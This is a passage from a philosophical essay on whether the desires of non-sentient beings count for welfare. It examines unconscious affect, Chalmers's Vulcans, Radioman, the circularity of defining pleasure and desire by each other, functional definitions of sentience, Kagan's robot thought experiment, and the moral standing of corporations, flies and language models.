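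A common objection is that the participants did feel something, but too faintly or briefly to notice. A very slight lift in mood might make someone pour a little more without changing how they describe their mood. The replication makes it less likely that the original result was a fluke, but it doesn't settle how to interpret that result. Prinz and Winkielman have both replied to the objection, and Mogensen claims only that the possibility of unconscious affect deserves to be taken seriously, which seems about right.

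Even if the participants did have unconscious affect, glimpsing an angry face without noticing it seems unlikely to have made them any worse off. Mogensen grants this, but points out that the reactions were so weak that any effect on welfare would be easy to miss. A better test would involve unconscious terror or rage, which no experimenter has induced subliminally in people. Mogensen turns instead to a story by Shelly Kagan about robots that plead and protest without being conscious, and admits that we shouldn't put much weight on our reactions to it. So the evidence that unconscious affect would matter comes from fiction, because the reactions offered as evidence that it exists were too weak to settle the question. Lennon, following Gwen Bradford, suggests that attitudes contribute much more to welfare when they are conscious, even if unconscious ones contribute something.

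The choice between Lin and Mogensen also affects how securely the theory excludes simple systems. Lin's version excludes anything without consciousness. What Mogensen's version excludes depends on what affect is, and there is no agreed account of what makes an affective state positive or negative. Many theories of emotion require a creature to register the state of its own body. A thermostat registers the state of the room, so it doesn't meet this requirement. But the chip that slows itself down when it gets hot does register its own state, and that state is dangerous. If fear required nothing more, the chip would be afraid. Presumably fear has to do much more, such as redirecting attention and changing many decisions at once. But a defender of unconscious affect must say how much more, as a defender of the belief requirement had to do for belief.

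### Vulcans

Requiring affect may also exclude beings that ought to count, such as the Vulcans Chalmers imagines, who never feel anything good or bad. They perceive, think and act, and they work hard to advance science or help the people around them because they judge these goals important, though achieving them doesn't make them happy. No known human is like this, but some people partly are. Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman who can't feel pain, also has little or no fear, anxiety or sadness, but she has plenty of positive feelings. People with anhedonia, a condition associated with major depression, have a greatly reduced ability to feel pleasure.

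On Heathwood's theory, a Vulcan physicist seems to gain nothing when her experiment works, because she was never attracted to the result. If a being has moral standing only when things can be good or bad for it, she may have no moral standing. Chalmers finds this unbelievable. He wouldn't kill five Vulcans to save one ordinary human, and he thinks killing a Vulcan is "roughly on a par with killing a human".

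Chalmers supports this judgement with an argument about people whose feelings are very weak. Let $m(a)$ be how much someone matters when the range of their feelings, from worst to best, is $a$. If Vulcans don't matter, then $m(0) = 0$. If $m(a)$ shrinks towards zero as $a$ does, then people with a narrow emotional range matter less than everyone else, which he calls monstrous. If $m(a)$ instead stays at about the ordinary human level for every $a$ above zero and drops suddenly to zero at $a = 0$, it is hard to see how such a tiny difference in feeling could make such an enormous moral difference.

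This is an awkward question, but Chalmers faces a version of it too. He tentatively suggests that conscious thought is what gives a being full moral status. If so, a being with the faintest conscious thought would matter as much as a human, and a similar being with none would matter much less. Any view that makes a capacity an all-or-nothing condition has a jump in moral importance like this one. The argument shows that the sentience requirement has a drawback, but doesn't show that Chalmers's alternative avoids it.

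Smithies, in *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status*, denies that Vulcans have moral standing and suspects that people who disagree aren't really imagining Vulcans. Imagining someone whose senses are numb isn't enough, because a motorcyclist on a powerful anaesthetic may have no bodily sensations and still be pleased that he survived the crash. A Vulcan can't be pleased about anything. She isn't glad when her sister recovers from an illness and wouldn't be sorry if her sister died.

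Smithies also points out that it would be monstrous to destroy a rainforest or a great painting to save a little time, yet neither has moral standing. They matter because of what they mean to beings that have it. Perhaps the judgement that it is wrong to kill a Vulcan shows only that Vulcans matter in this way. Chalmers answers that killing the Vulcan still seems about as bad if we suppose the death affects nobody else. This is a good answer about a Vulcan's value to others, but Smithies also allows that a conscious life may be valuable in itself without being good for the one who lives it, as a beautiful world might be valuable with nobody in it. A Vulcan's life could have this kind of value even if its death affected nobody else.

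Smithies's example is the Blob, a creature that drifts along the ocean floor, sees colours and has thoughts such as "That is red". It can't move itself, and it is indifferent to everything, including its own survival. The Blob is a kind of Vulcan by Chalmers's definition, but it is very hard to say what would be good or bad for it. Seeing more red things wouldn't make it better off. Chalmers is unsure about a blob that only experiences light, but he is inclined to think that one capable of conscious thought would have moral standing.

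The Blob is a good reason to doubt that consciousness is enough for welfare, but it doesn't settle whether the physicist is a welfare subject. Unlike the Blob, she has projects. If those projects are desires of the kind that matter, she can be a welfare subject even though the Blob isn't.

### Radioman's reasons

Smithies argues that they are not desires of that kind, using an example from the philosopher Warren Quinn. Radioman is disposed to turn on any radio he sees that is off. He doesn't want to hear music, the news or anything else. He gets no pleasure from a radio being on and doesn't mind when one is off. His disposition isn't a reflex, since he wouldn't press the switch if he thought it would set off a bomb. By the functional definition, he wants radios to be on. Yet he seems to have no reason to turn them on, even when he would lose nothing by it, and doing so doesn't seem to benefit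 him.

Smithies concludes more generally that a being can have welfare only if it has desires or similar attitudes that justify it in acting. He argues that these attitudes justify action by disposing the being to feel pleasure in the thought of what it wants. Radioman and all Vulcans lack that disposition. Smithies starts from Peter Railton's idea that what is good for someone must be something they would find at least somewhat attractive or compelling if they were rational and aware. Otherwise people could be completely alienated from their own good.

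Chalmers thinks Radioman has some reason to turn on radios, though not a very good one. He also sees little resemblance between Radioman and a Vulcan. Suppose a Vulcan stays late in the laboratory because she believes a vaccine would save lives. Unlike Radioman, she has a view about why her goal is worth pursuing.

Smithies thinks that believing it is valuable to turn on radios wouldn't itself give Radioman a reason to do so. If he held the belief for no reason, it would be unjustified and couldn't justify anything. If he had good grounds for it, those grounds would justify his action, and the belief would only pass the justification along. By contrast, someone who takes pleasure in the thought of a cold beer doesn't need a further reason for the pleasure, so the chain of reasons can stop there. Chalmers replies that one could use the same argument against beliefs about mathematics, and that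 the usual answers are available in both cases. Some beliefs may need no further support, rest on intuitions, or support one another.

Chalmers seems to have the stronger argument here. Feelings can be unreasonable too, as people terrified of moths often admit. If a groundless pleasure in the thought of radios being on could give Radioman a reason, we need to know why a groundless conviction that they should be on could not. Smithies thinks that parents who take pleasure in the thought of their children doing well have a reason to help them for the children's own sake, so his explanation isn't that pleasure gives people reasons because it is good for them.

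Quinn himself thought that Radioman lacks the thought that turning on radios leads to something good. Smithies objects that young children and animals can reasonably act on their desires without any thoughts about value. He also cites Huckleberry Finn, who is right to help Jim escape from slavery although he believes he ought to turn Jim in. These examples show that a desire can matter without a judgement behind it, but not that a judgement is never enough. Perhaps a desire can matter either because its object attracts someone or because they think it worth pursuing. Radioman neither feels attracted to turning on radios nor thinks it worth doing, and the thermostat is much more like him than like the Vulcan with the vaccine.

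### Wanting without liking

Some philosophers doubt that anyone could pursue a goal without any affect, in which case motivated Vulcans would be impossible. Chalmers responds that people do ordinary chores without getting pleasure from them, and he cites research by Berridge, who also worked on the drink experiments. Neuroscientists distinguish "liking" something, which is the pleasure response, from "wanting" it, which is the pull that the thing or a reminder of it has on attention and behaviour. Different brain systems produce the two, and either can occur without the other. For example, a person with an addiction may crave a drug intensely but hardly enjoy it any more. If wanting can occur without liking, Chalmers argues, it is hard to see why a creature with no capacity for affect couldn't want things.

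This makes Vulcans more plausible, but an addict's craving is not much like a Vulcan's goal. The Vulcan pursues science because she thinks it important, whereas the addict may crave the drug while firmly believing that it would be better to stop. The addict also still has the brain systems for pleasure, and could well be miserable. So the research doesn't show that a creature with no affect would have projects, though it doesn't rule that out.

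Wanting without liking also raises a problem for attitudinal desire. Sumner and Heathwood describe attraction as if being drawn to something and being pleased by it went together, but the addict is strongly drawn to the drug and not at all pleased by it. If being drawn to something is enough, Mogensen is wrong to think that attitudinal desire needs positive affect. If it isn't enough, some of people's most powerful desires don't count. The second answer is easier to accept than it sounds, because going without the drug is usually horrible, and a desire theorist can say that the addict is averse to that. In Parfit's example, the craving is neither pleasant nor painful and the addict never has to go without, so it is much less tempting to think that each dose is a benefit.

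The same distinction applies to the drink experiments. Berridge and Winkielman presented their results as a case of unconscious "liking", but how much people pour and drink measures wanting more directly than liking. The happy faces may just have made the drink more tempting to people who were already thirsty. That effect would be unconscious, but it wouldn't be the kind of positive affect that Mogensen needs.

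### Conscious motivation

Luke Roelofs proposes a position between Smithies's and Chalmers's, on which a being has moral standing if it has conscious states that present it with reasons to act. Pains and cravings do this, and perhaps so does a conscious judgement that a goal is worth pursuing. As Smithies notes, Roelofs officially leaves open which kinds of consciousness can motivate a being in the right way, and whether Vulcans count depends on the answer. Zombies and thermostats don't count, and neither does the Blob, because nothing it experiences presents it with a reason to act.

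Chalmers finds this much more plausible than requiring pleasure or pain, but worries that it still excludes too many beings. He imagines pure thinkers who have rich conscious thoughts about mathematics or philosophy but no sensations, no affect and no motivation to act. He thinks that killing one would be comparable to killing an ordinary human. Lennon describes a case that suggests otherwise, Cognitive Coma Kim, whose conscious life consists entirely of random numerals running through their head. Kim wants nothing, enjoys nothing and is indifferent to the numerals. Lennon concludes that nothing goes well for Kim because nothing matters to Kim. It is hard to disagree, and the pure thinkers may seem so different because we picture them as interested in the mathematics. If they want to go on thinking about it, as Chalmers admits they might, then they have conscious motivation and Roelofs can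 count them.

But Roelofs's view is about who matters, and a desire theorist can't simply turn it into a view about which satisfied desires are good for someone. When you left the last slice of pizza, you consciously judged that taking it would be bad manners, and this judgement gave you a reason to leave it. If conscious judgements were enough to make a desire count, leaving the pizza would have been good for you, and the case would again be a problem for the theory. The Vulcan physicist's desire for her experiment to work seems to be the same sort of desire as yours to be polite. Someone who says she benefits when the experiment works has to explain why you don't benefit from your good manners.

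Mogensen avoids this difficulty by distinguishing two ways of imagining Vulcans. If a Vulcan lacks only pleasant and unpleasant feelings, Mogensen thinks she may still have affect, because he doesn't think positive affect has to feel pleasant. People seem to enjoy horror films, for example, even though the films produce negative emotions. So the physicist might be enthusiastic about her experiment in every way except that the enthusiasm doesn't feel good, and her desire would count. If she has no affect at all, Mogensen accepts that satisfying her desires doesn't benefit her. He doesn't infer that killing her would be permissible, because other things may be good for her, or she may be entitled to some respect as a conscious being even if nothing can benefit or harm her.

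Appealing to respect means giving up Singer and Chalmers's shared assumption that only welfare subjects have moral standing. But the appeal fits our reactions to Vulcans quite well. Chalmers's examples are about killing Vulcans, and it is much less clear what to say about doing them favours. Suppose you have a free hour and could either help an entirely unemotional Vulcan finish a proof that nobody else will ever use or cheer up a friend who is having a slightly bad day. Most people would probably cheer up the friend, but would still be appalled if someone killed the Vulcan to save an hour.

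## Defining sentience without going in a circle

The sentience requirement and the restriction to attitudinal desires both assume that we know what it is for something to feel good or bad. Sentience is the capacity for pleasant or unpleasant experiences, so to know which beings are sentient we need to know what makes an experience pleasant. Some philosophers think an experience is pleasant because the being having it wants to be having it. Others think that wanting something consists in taking pleasure in it. Someone who accepts both views has defined pleasure and desire in terms of each other, much as Stalnaker did with belief and desire.

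### Pleasure defined by desire

The pressure of a massage, the taste of a beer and the smell of fresh bread are all pleasant, but they don't seem to have any one feeling in common. Heathwood (2006), in *The reduction of sensory pleasure to desire*, argues that they share being wanted by the person feeling them. This also explains why pleasure has an opposite. If pleasantness and unpleasantness were just two feelings, it would be hard to see why they are opposites, since a note on a piano isn't the opposite of a note on a banjo. But wanting to have a sensation and wanting not to have it are opposites in the way a statement and its negation are.

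The simplest version of this theory has counterexamples. Someone who cleans a cut with rubbing alcohol may want to feel the sting because it means the alcohol is working, but the sting isn't pleasant. So for a sensation to be pleasant, the person must want it for its own sake. Someone else may long to taste a sugary cereal they loved as a child, then find it far too sweet. They wanted a taste of that kind, but they don't want the particular taste now in their mouth. Heathwood's final definition handles both cases. On this definition, a sensation is pleasant for someone at a given time if and only if, at that time, they want that particular sensation to be occurring for its own sake. It is unpleasant if they want it not to be occurring.

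One objection is that this gets things backwards, since people want pleasant sensations *because* they are pleasant. Heathwood replies that you can order a beer because you will find the taste pleasant, which on his theory means that you order it because you expect to want the taste once you have it. But he admits that while you are drinking, the taste is pleasant because you want it, and that most people would say the opposite. He accepts this because he thinks the alternatives either leave pleasantness unexplained or explain it by values.

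### Desire defined by pleasure

Smithies, in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, defends the reverse view, that to desire something is to feel, or be disposed to feel, pleasure at the imagined prospect of having it or displeasure at the imagined prospect of not having it.

The definition mentions imagining because a simpler version, on which you would be pleased if you believed you had the thing, doesn't work. Charlotte once saw an odd sport on television and wants to see it again, but only because she doesn't know whether she ever will. If she found out either way, she would lose interest. She has the desire but isn't disposed to be pleased by the news that it will be satisfied, though she does enjoy imagining the game. Similarly, Helena in *A Midsummer Night's Dream* can't be pleased that Demetrius loves her, since she knows he doesn't, but it pleases her to imagine that he does.

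Smithies also argues against defining pleasure by desire. Barbara, who is depressed without knowing it, is watching the same sport. She asks the bartender not to change the channel, and he doesn't. She has what she wants and knows it, but she feels nothing. The example isn't quite decisive, because Barbara keeps watching in the hope that she will start to enjoy the game, so her desire looks more like the desire for the sting of the alcohol. A better example would be a depressed father who wants his daughter to do well for her own sake, hears that she has, and feels nothing.

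### How the two definitions make a circle

Heathwood and Smithies each avoid circularity. Heathwood takes desire as basic, describes it only as favouring something or giving it a mental "thumbs up", and defines pleasure in terms of it. Smithies takes pleasure as basic, defines desire in terms of it, and doubts that anyone can analyse pleasure in terms of desire. The circle arises only for someone who uses both definitions. A desire theorist has a motive to do so, because Smithies's definition of desire would exclude the thermostat, which takes no pleasure in imagining a warm room, and Heathwood's definition of pleasure would explain what pleasure is.

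Suppose this theorist wants to know whether a massage is pleasant. According to Heathwood's definition, it is pleasant if the person wants to be feeling it. According to Smithies's, the person wants to be feeling it if they are disposed to take pleasure in imagining it. Imagining isn't the kind of sensation that Heathwood's definition covers, but he extends the idea in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, where he takes pleasure in general to be the subjective satisfaction of desire. So whether the person takes pleasure in imagining the massage again depends on what they want, and the theorist can keep applying the two definitions without ever finding out whether the massage is pleasant.

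Replacing "pleasure" with a related word doesn't avoid the circle. Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, connect desire with feelings of attraction and aversion instead of pleasure. But Heathwood, defending his theory, argues that wanting a sensation for its own sake involves being attracted to it, which involves liking it, which involves finding it pleasant. Explaining one of these terms by the others won't help anyone who doesn't already understand at least one of them.

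People may still want every sensation they find pleasant and enjoy imagining everything they want, since both claims can be true without either explaining the other. But Heathwood offers the first claim as an analysis of pleasure, Smithies offers the second as an analysis of desire, and the two analyses can't both be right. Lewis's method of joint definition can't solve this problem unless the theory also connects pleasure and desire to something else. His method worked for the belief that a room is cold because the theory also included rooms and heating. A theory that only linked pleasure and desire to each other would fit any two states that go together.

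### What becomes of the sentience requirement

A desire theorist who accepts only Heathwood's definition avoids the circle, but then uses the notion of desire to specify which desires count. The sentience requirement becomes, roughly, that a desire counts only if its holder can have sensations that it wants to be having or wants not to be having.

The sentience requirement isn't viciously circular, because Heathwood defines pleasure in terms of desires in general. If he had defined it in terms of the desires that count, we would have to know which desires count before we could apply the requirement. Similarly, a library can lend its rare books only to people who have already returned an ordinary book.

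More seriously, the requirement loses its rationale. It was attractive because pain seems bad for whoever feels it, whatever the right theory of desire. On Heathwood's theory, a pain is unpleasant because the person wants it to stop, so its badness is just that of a frustrated desire. If a desire matters only because its holder can suffer, then on this theory it matters only because its holder has certain other desires, about sensations. It isn't obvious why desires about sensations should be special. Imagine a conscious scientist who is passionate about her work but indifferent to every taste, ache and itch. She has no pleasant or unpleasant sensations, but it may still matter to her whether her experiment succeeds.

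Heathwood's wider theory of pleasure can include the scientist. It holds that being pleased that something is so means wanting it to be so and believing that it is. But if "want" means having a functional desire, and if we attribute beliefs as freely as McCarthy did, then a thermostat in a warm enough room wants the room to be OK and believes that it is. It is therefore pleased, although it has no experiences. A filter that admitted anything capable of such pleasure would be nearly the same as the belief requirement.

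To avoid this, one can say that pleasure involves only affective desires, as Heathwood has more recently suggested about happiness. That excludes the thermostat if an affective desire is more than a disposition to act. But Smithies warns that the theory of pleasure becomes trivial if affective desires are defined as the ones that make people feel pleasure whenever they think they have what they want. The same circle would then appear within a single theory, because pleasure would be defined by affective desires and affective desires by pleasure.

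Smithies's own definition makes the sentience requirement redundant, because if having a desire means being disposed to feel pleasure or displeasure, only sentient beings can have desires. That would suit desire theorists who dislike having a separate requirement. But Smithies thinks that some simple animals may feel pleasure and displeasure without being able to imagine anything. They would have likes and dislikes but no desires, so their suffering wouldn't count on a desire-based theory. He concludes that we should replace such theories with ones that count pleasure as well as desire.

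Defining pleasure in terms of desire has the opposite result for animals. Wilcox (2017), in *The Agency Account of Moral Status*, analyses pleasant feelings as satisfied desires and argues that any sentient animal must therefore have desires and be able to act on them. So the choice of definition determines whether an animal that can suffer but can't imagine has any desires that could count morally.

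### Sentience as whatever deserves moral concern

A different circle appears if we define a sentient being as one that has the kind of inner states that matter morally. The sentience requirement then becomes the rule that a desire counts only if its holder has such states. Someone who thinks a thermostat's setting matters morally can accept this rule and still count the thermostat's desire.

Few people would deliberately give a circular definition of sentience, but it is easy to use one by accident. Chalmers points out that people use "sentience" for consciousness in general, for the capacity to feel good or bad, and sometimes just for responding to one's surroundings, which a thermostat does. If we choose one of these meanings because it excludes thermostats, we can't then cite their lack of sentience as a reason to exclude them from moral consideration.

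Moral judgements can still have some influence on our concepts. Heathwood relies on one when he decides which concept to analyse. An itch or a bout of nausea can be dreadful without strictly being a pain. He imagines a torturer called Tina who makes her victims wear itchy wool, feeds them rotten food and holds their heads under water, taking care never to cause anything that qualifies as pain. A principle against inflicting needless pain should condemn her but, taken strictly, it doesn't, so he concludes that moral philosophers need the concept of unpleasantness instead. His argument is reasonable because we could already tell that itching and nausea are unpleasant, so the moral judgement only helps him choose between two familiar concepts.

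Henry Sidgwick's definition of pleasure, which Heathwood quotes, is also evaluative without being circular in this way. He defined pleasure as a feeling that an intelligent being at least implicitly apprehends as desirable. The being evaluates its own feeling, so we don't need to know beforehand whether the being matters. But to feel pleasure, a newborn baby or a fish would have to apprehend its feeling as desirable, which seems a lot to require.

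### Ways of stopping the regress

Perhaps nobody needs a verbal definition. People can explain what they mean by "sentience" with examples, such as toothache, nausea, the warmth of the sun and the taste of a peach. They can contrast these with bodily processes that don't feel like anything, such as hair growth. Sentience is then the capacity for whatever the first group has and the second lacks.

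This explanation requires neither a theory of desire nor a moral judgement, so it avoids both circles. It works well if the examples have one obvious thing in common, but pleasures don't seem to, which was Heathwood's puzzle. He would say people are instead noticing that they want some of these feelings and want to be rid of others. Another drawback is that the clear examples come from human life. A thermostat hardly resembles a person with toothache, so we can fairly safely leave it out. But a crab resembles the person in some ways but not others, and the examples don't determine which resemblances matter.

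A bolder response is to treat pleasantness as a quality that people know from experience and can't define. Every chain of definitions has to stop somewhere, and stopping at a feeling that nearly everyone has had is not a serious problem. Heathwood objects that this makes pleasantness a basic quality that can't be explained. It is also harder to explain why pleasures are so varied and why they have an opposite. Smithies can answer part of this, because he thinks pleasure is both a feeling and a favourable attitude towards something, and the opposite of a favourable attitude is an unfavourable one.

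But if a feeling has no definition in terms of what it does, its connection with behaviour is loose. Smithies accepts this consequence and discusses David Lewis's example of a madman whose pain feels just like anyone else's but makes him hold his hand in the flame. On Smithies's view, the madman wants the pain to stop, although he does everything he can to prolong it. It also follows that desire can have a purely functional definition only if feeling pleasure has one. A desire theorist who accepted the functional definition of desire because it lets us know what aliens want would have to give up that definition.

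Someone who prefers to define pleasure by desire can leave desire undefined, as Heathwood does, but this has a cost in the theory of consciousness. A pleasant experience has to be an experience as well as being pleasant. A popular scientific-minded account of experience is representationalism, on which what an experience is like consists entirely in what it represents. It would be convenient to explain experience by representation and pleasantness by desire, but Kinakin (2026), in *Why representationalists can't be desire theorists (and vice versa)*, argues that nobody can consistently do both. The argument goes roughly as follows:

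1. If representationalism is true, people can't attend directly to their experiences. When you try to attend to your experience of tasting honey, all you find is the sweetness of the honey.
2. If an experience is pleasant because you want to be having it, you must be directly aware of the experience, since your desire is about it.
3. So if representationalism is true, experiences aren't pleasant because people want to be having them.

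Kinakin considers the reply that you might only *believe* that you are having the experience you want, without being directly aware of it. He thinks this makes pleasure too indirect, which seems right, because enjoying honey isn't much like believing that a wish has come true. A better reply may be that the desire is about what the experience represents. On this view, someone with a burnt hand wants the hand not to be in the condition it seems to be in. But people also take painkillers, which don't heal the burn. The natural explanation is that they want to be rid of the pain itself, and a desire about the hand doesn't explain that. So Kinakin's argument gives the desire theorist a good reason to look for another account of consciousness, but not a reason to think there isn't one.

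#### Defining sentience by what it does

A functional definition would avoid both circles by describing the job that pleasant and unpleasant states do. Chalmers mentions the proposal that positive affect is reward, or expected reward, in a system that learns by reinforcement, though he says there is little agreement about it. The basic mechanism is very simple. The system stores an estimate $V$ of how good the result of some action will be. When it acts and gets a reward $r$, it changes the estimate:

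$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha\,(r - V)$$

Here $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how fast the system learns. If the result is better than expected, $r - V$ is positive and the system becomes more likely to repeat the action. If pleasure were nothing more than this, a few lines of code would be enough to produce it, and even the controller that comes to favour the faster of two heaters would feel pleasure whenever a heater did better than expected.

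More elaborate definitions have similar trouble. In the comments on SelfAwarePatterns' *The semantic indeterminacy of sentience*, a reader suggests that a system suffers if it has more than one goal, detects that one goal isn't met, and responds in a way that harms its other goals without helping that one. This describes chronic pain quite well, since chronic pain stops people from doing other things and achieves nothing. The blogger worries, however, that giving moral weight to goals would mean considering the goals of a laptop. Suppose a laptop is exporting a video while lying on a duvet that blocks its fan. By the reader's definition, the laptop is suffering if it slows down to protect itself from the heat, which delays the video, but keeps getting hotter.

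One could add conditions to the definition until the laptop no longer qualified, as defenders of the belief requirement did with belief. But each condition would need a reason besides excluding laptops. Otherwise, the definition would depend on a prior judgement about which states deserve concern.

#### Leaving the definition to science

Perhaps sentience can be defined the way gold was. People used clear samples and rough tests to recognise gold long before anyone knew about atomic numbers, and chemists later discovered what the samples had in common. Researchers could similarly begin with people in pain, look for markers such as nursing a wound or giving up food to get a painkiller, and then try to discover the mechanism that explains these markers. If they found one, it would define sentience better than any list of examples, and they could check whether other animals, such as crabs, have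 the same mechanism.

This is the most attractive approach for animals, but it assumes that there is one thing to discover. SelfAwarePatterns discusses Jonathan Birch's book *The Edge of Sentience*, which distinguishes views on which consciousness is a single natural kind from views on which it is several. If it is several, it would be like jade, which turned out to be two different minerals. Some animals might then have one of the mechanisms behind human suffering without the others, and scientists couldn't tell us which mechanism the word "sentience" refers to. Defining sentience by a mechanism found in vertebrate brains might also be too narrow, just as defining desire as a brain state would wrongly exclude aliens with other organs.

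### Borderline cases

Even a good definition may not draw a sharp line. Birch distinguishes two ways sentience could have evolved gradually. It might have begun suddenly, in a very simple form, and become richer over time. Or there might have been no definite beginning, so for some animals there is no fact about whether they were sentient. SelfAwarePatterns thinks the second view is true, and infers that the ethics of sentience must be indeterminate too.

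Many people find it hard to conceive of a creature that is neither sentient nor not sentient. However faint we imagine its pain to be, it still seems to be pain. Birch doesn't think this is a good reason to rule such creatures out, and he is surely right that what people can imagine doesn't limit what can exist. We may only be able to imagine an experience by having a faint version of it, in which case we couldn't imagine borderline experiences even if they existed.

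A distinction can be useful even if it has borderline cases. Some men are borderline bald, but many are clearly bald or clearly not, and a thermostat could likewise be clearly not sentient. Borderline cases are still awkward for a rule that counts every desire either fully or not at all. A desire theorist could instead multiply each term in the sum of satisfied desires by a number $g_i$ between 0 and 1 that represents how sentient the holder is, making the total $\sum_i g_i s_i e_i$.

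This removes the sudden jump, but it may not give the right answer. If it is indeterminate whether a worm feels pain, it doesn't follow that the worm's pain is half as bad as definite pain. There may be no answer to how much the worm's desires count, and so sometimes no answer to which act is best. That is uncomfortable, but a theory that gives answers in most cases is still worth having.

### Conscious thermostats

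Sentience might also be much more common than people think. Panpsychists hold that consciousness is a basic feature of the physical world, found even in its smallest parts. Birch treats this as a view on which people can reasonably disagree. A panpsychist can still deny that a thermostat is conscious, because its particles could have experiences without the thermostat having any of its own, just as a crowd of conscious people need not itself be conscious.

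In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), Chalmers went further and suggested that a thermostat might have some minimal experience. He was exploring the speculative idea that wherever there is information, there is experience. A simple thermostat has three relevant states, which make it heat, cool or do nothing, so it might have three very simple experiences. He compared them to seeing nothing but black, white or grey, but said that even these were probably too rich.

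If Chalmers's suggestion is right, requiring consciousness doesn't exclude the thermostat. Requiring sentience might still exclude it, because its three experiences may be neutral, and neutral experiences don't feel good or bad. Whether they are neutral depends on what makes an experience unpleasant. If unpleasantness is an undefinable felt quality, a cold room might or might not feel bad to the thermostat, and we couldn't tell which from its behavior.

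On a desire theory of pleasure, an experience is unpleasant because its subject wants it to stop. Combined with the functional definition of desire, this theory could imply that a thermostat suffers. Suppose the thermostat has a simple experience whenever its sensor is cold. It is disposed to act in a way that ends this experience, so it would seem to want the experience to stop. One can reply that Heathwood's definition requires a desire about the experience, while the thermostat's desire is about the room. But it is already unclear whether a thermostat's goal is a warm room or a warm sensor, and it would be strange if whether it suffers depended on that. Someone who takes conscious thermostats seriously therefore has a strong reason not to combine the two views.

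The sentience requirement could be true even if thermostats were sentient, but it would then be useless to anyone who adopted it to exclude thermostats.

### Defining sentience and detecting it

People who object that sentience is too obscure to be a moral criterion may mean that we can't define it or that we can't detect it. An anaesthetist may be unable to tell whether a patient who has had a paralysing drug is in pain, but everyone understands what it would be for the patient to be in pain, and the pain would matter just as much if no instrument could detect it. Similarly, someone may be unable to find out whether crabs are sentient and still be right that crabs' desires count only if crabs are sentient. Their criterion is hard to apply, and they may need to be cautious with crabs.

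Being unable to define sentience can be a more serious problem, depending on why we can't define it. If we just can't put pleasantness into other words, clear examples may still give the word a definite meaning, and the sentience requirement survives. But suppose nothing about our examples, our concepts or the world settles whether the laptop on the duvet is suffering. More research on the laptop wouldn't help, because engineers already know how it works. We then couldn't use the sentience requirement to decide whether to include the laptop, and anyone who excluded it would be relying on some other reason.

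## Arguments for counting the desires of non-sentient agents

The sentience requirement excludes every being that can't feel good or bad, including any that could make long-term plans, keep promises and ask others not to destroy them. If the desires of such beings would count, the requirement is false, even if it gives the right answer about laptops and thermostats, which are easy to leave out because hardly anyone feels drawn to care about them.

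### Kagan's robot mother and child

In *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (2019), the philosopher Shelly Kagan imagines that people discover a civilisation of robots on another planet. According to our best theory of consciousness, the robots have no experiences, but they make art, have friends and raise families. In his example, you are a scientist who wants to know how they work, so you catch a small one, which protests, and prepare to cut it open. As Mogensen relates the story, its mother runs up, begs you to let it go and angrily insists that you have no right to treat her child as a mere thing. Kagan thinks you obviously must stop, and says it doesn't matter to him that the robots aren't sentient.

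Kagan concludes that agency is enough for moral standing. He defines an agent as something with preferences about itself that guide what it does, and he understands preferences as functional desires. Someone might object that, strictly speaking, only conscious beings can have preferences. Kagan replies that even on that definition, non-sentient robots would have states that play the same role, and that those states would be enough for moral standing.

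Mogensen agrees that cutting up the child would be wrong, but thinks Kagan is mistaken about why. On Mogensen's view, we react to the child's protests and the mother's desperation and anger, which make the robots seem to have emotions. Mogensen tests this by comparing the robots with corporations, which also seem to be agents in Kagan's sense. Several philosophers argue that a corporation can have attitudes of its own.

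A vote illustrates their reasoning. Suppose a firm will enter a new market if and only if the market is growing and the firm can supply it. The first of its three directors believes both things, the second believes only that the market is growing, and the third believes only that the firm can supply it. Each claim wins by two votes to one, so a board that follows its own votes is committed to entering. The firm's view is then that it should enter, although two of its three directors think it shouldn't.

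A firm may also try hard to survive. Yet breaking up a firm doesn't horrify anyone the way cutting up the small robot does, and few people think firms matter for their own sake. Kagan could reply that we already care about a firm's workers and owners, and are reluctant to count their interests twice. That may explain some of the difference, but we don't seem to feel any further sympathy for the firm itself.

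The comparison counts against the claim that agency is enough, but it doesn't show that emotion makes the difference, because corporations lack consciousness as well as emotion. We may react to the robots as we do because we can't help picturing them as conscious, however they are described. Mogensen therefore puts only a little weight on the case.

We can separate agency from emotion by changing the story. Suppose the mother arrives and calmly displays a message saying that she ranks the small robot's survival above all her other goals. She blocks the door, offers you a trade and calls for help. She is as much an agent as before, but the scene is much less horrifying, which suggests that Mogensen is at least partly right. Many people would probably still hesitate, either because of her agency or because they doubt the theory of consciousness.

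In *Robots with Moral Status?*, DeGrazia (2022) applies his view that caring about an aim involves feeling to robots in general. On this view, either the mother in Kagan's story cares about her child and the scientists were wrong about her, or she doesn't care and her pleading is misleading. Mogensen would say that she might care without feeling anything, since he thinks there can be unconscious emotions. The evidence for unconscious emotions is inconclusive, but DeGrazia can't rule them out just by saying that caring has to be felt.

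The disagreement also affects real animals. Biologists are unsure whether flies are conscious, but Mogensen describes experiments in which flies seem afraid. When something like a predator repeatedly passes overhead, the flies walk and hop more with each pass, and take tens of seconds to settle down. The passes also affect whether hungry flies stay near food. Flies given the anti-anxiety drug diazepam are more willing to explore open spaces they normally avoid. If an emotion can matter without being felt, flies might have moral standing even if they aren't conscious.

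On Mogensen's view, the case for counting the desires of present language models is weaker than the case for flies, even though the models are far better at planning. According to many theories, emotions involve monitoring one's own body, and a language model typically has no body. But Mogensen worries that these theories describe how emotions arise in animals and may not apply to every possible mind.

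### From desire theories to welfare without consciousness

Kagan and the philosopher Gwen Bradford also offer an argument that doesn't depend on how we feel about robots:

1. Satisfying a being's desires is good for it.
2. Some possible beings without consciousness have desires.
3. Anything for which something can be good is a welfare subject.
4. So some possible beings without consciousness are welfare subjects.

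The argument also bears on the view that welfare consists of several goods, such as friendship, knowledge and getting what one wants, because the first premise allows for goods other than satisfied desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reason in much the same way about language agents, such as the one that planned a Valentine's Day party.

Mogensen objects that the first premise leaves out the usual restrictions on which desires count, so the argument's defenders still have to show that an unconscious being can have desires of the right kind. If only attitudinal desires count, a party planner benefits only if it is in some way enthusiastic about the party, and its skill at planning doesn't show that it is. Mogensen told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in an interview that the simple argument got him interested in the topic but that he doesn't quite believe it.

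Someone who counts every desire, as Lukas does, can't make this objection. But the simple argument then applies to corporations too, so either a company benefits when it gets the market share it wants, or the theory needs a restriction.

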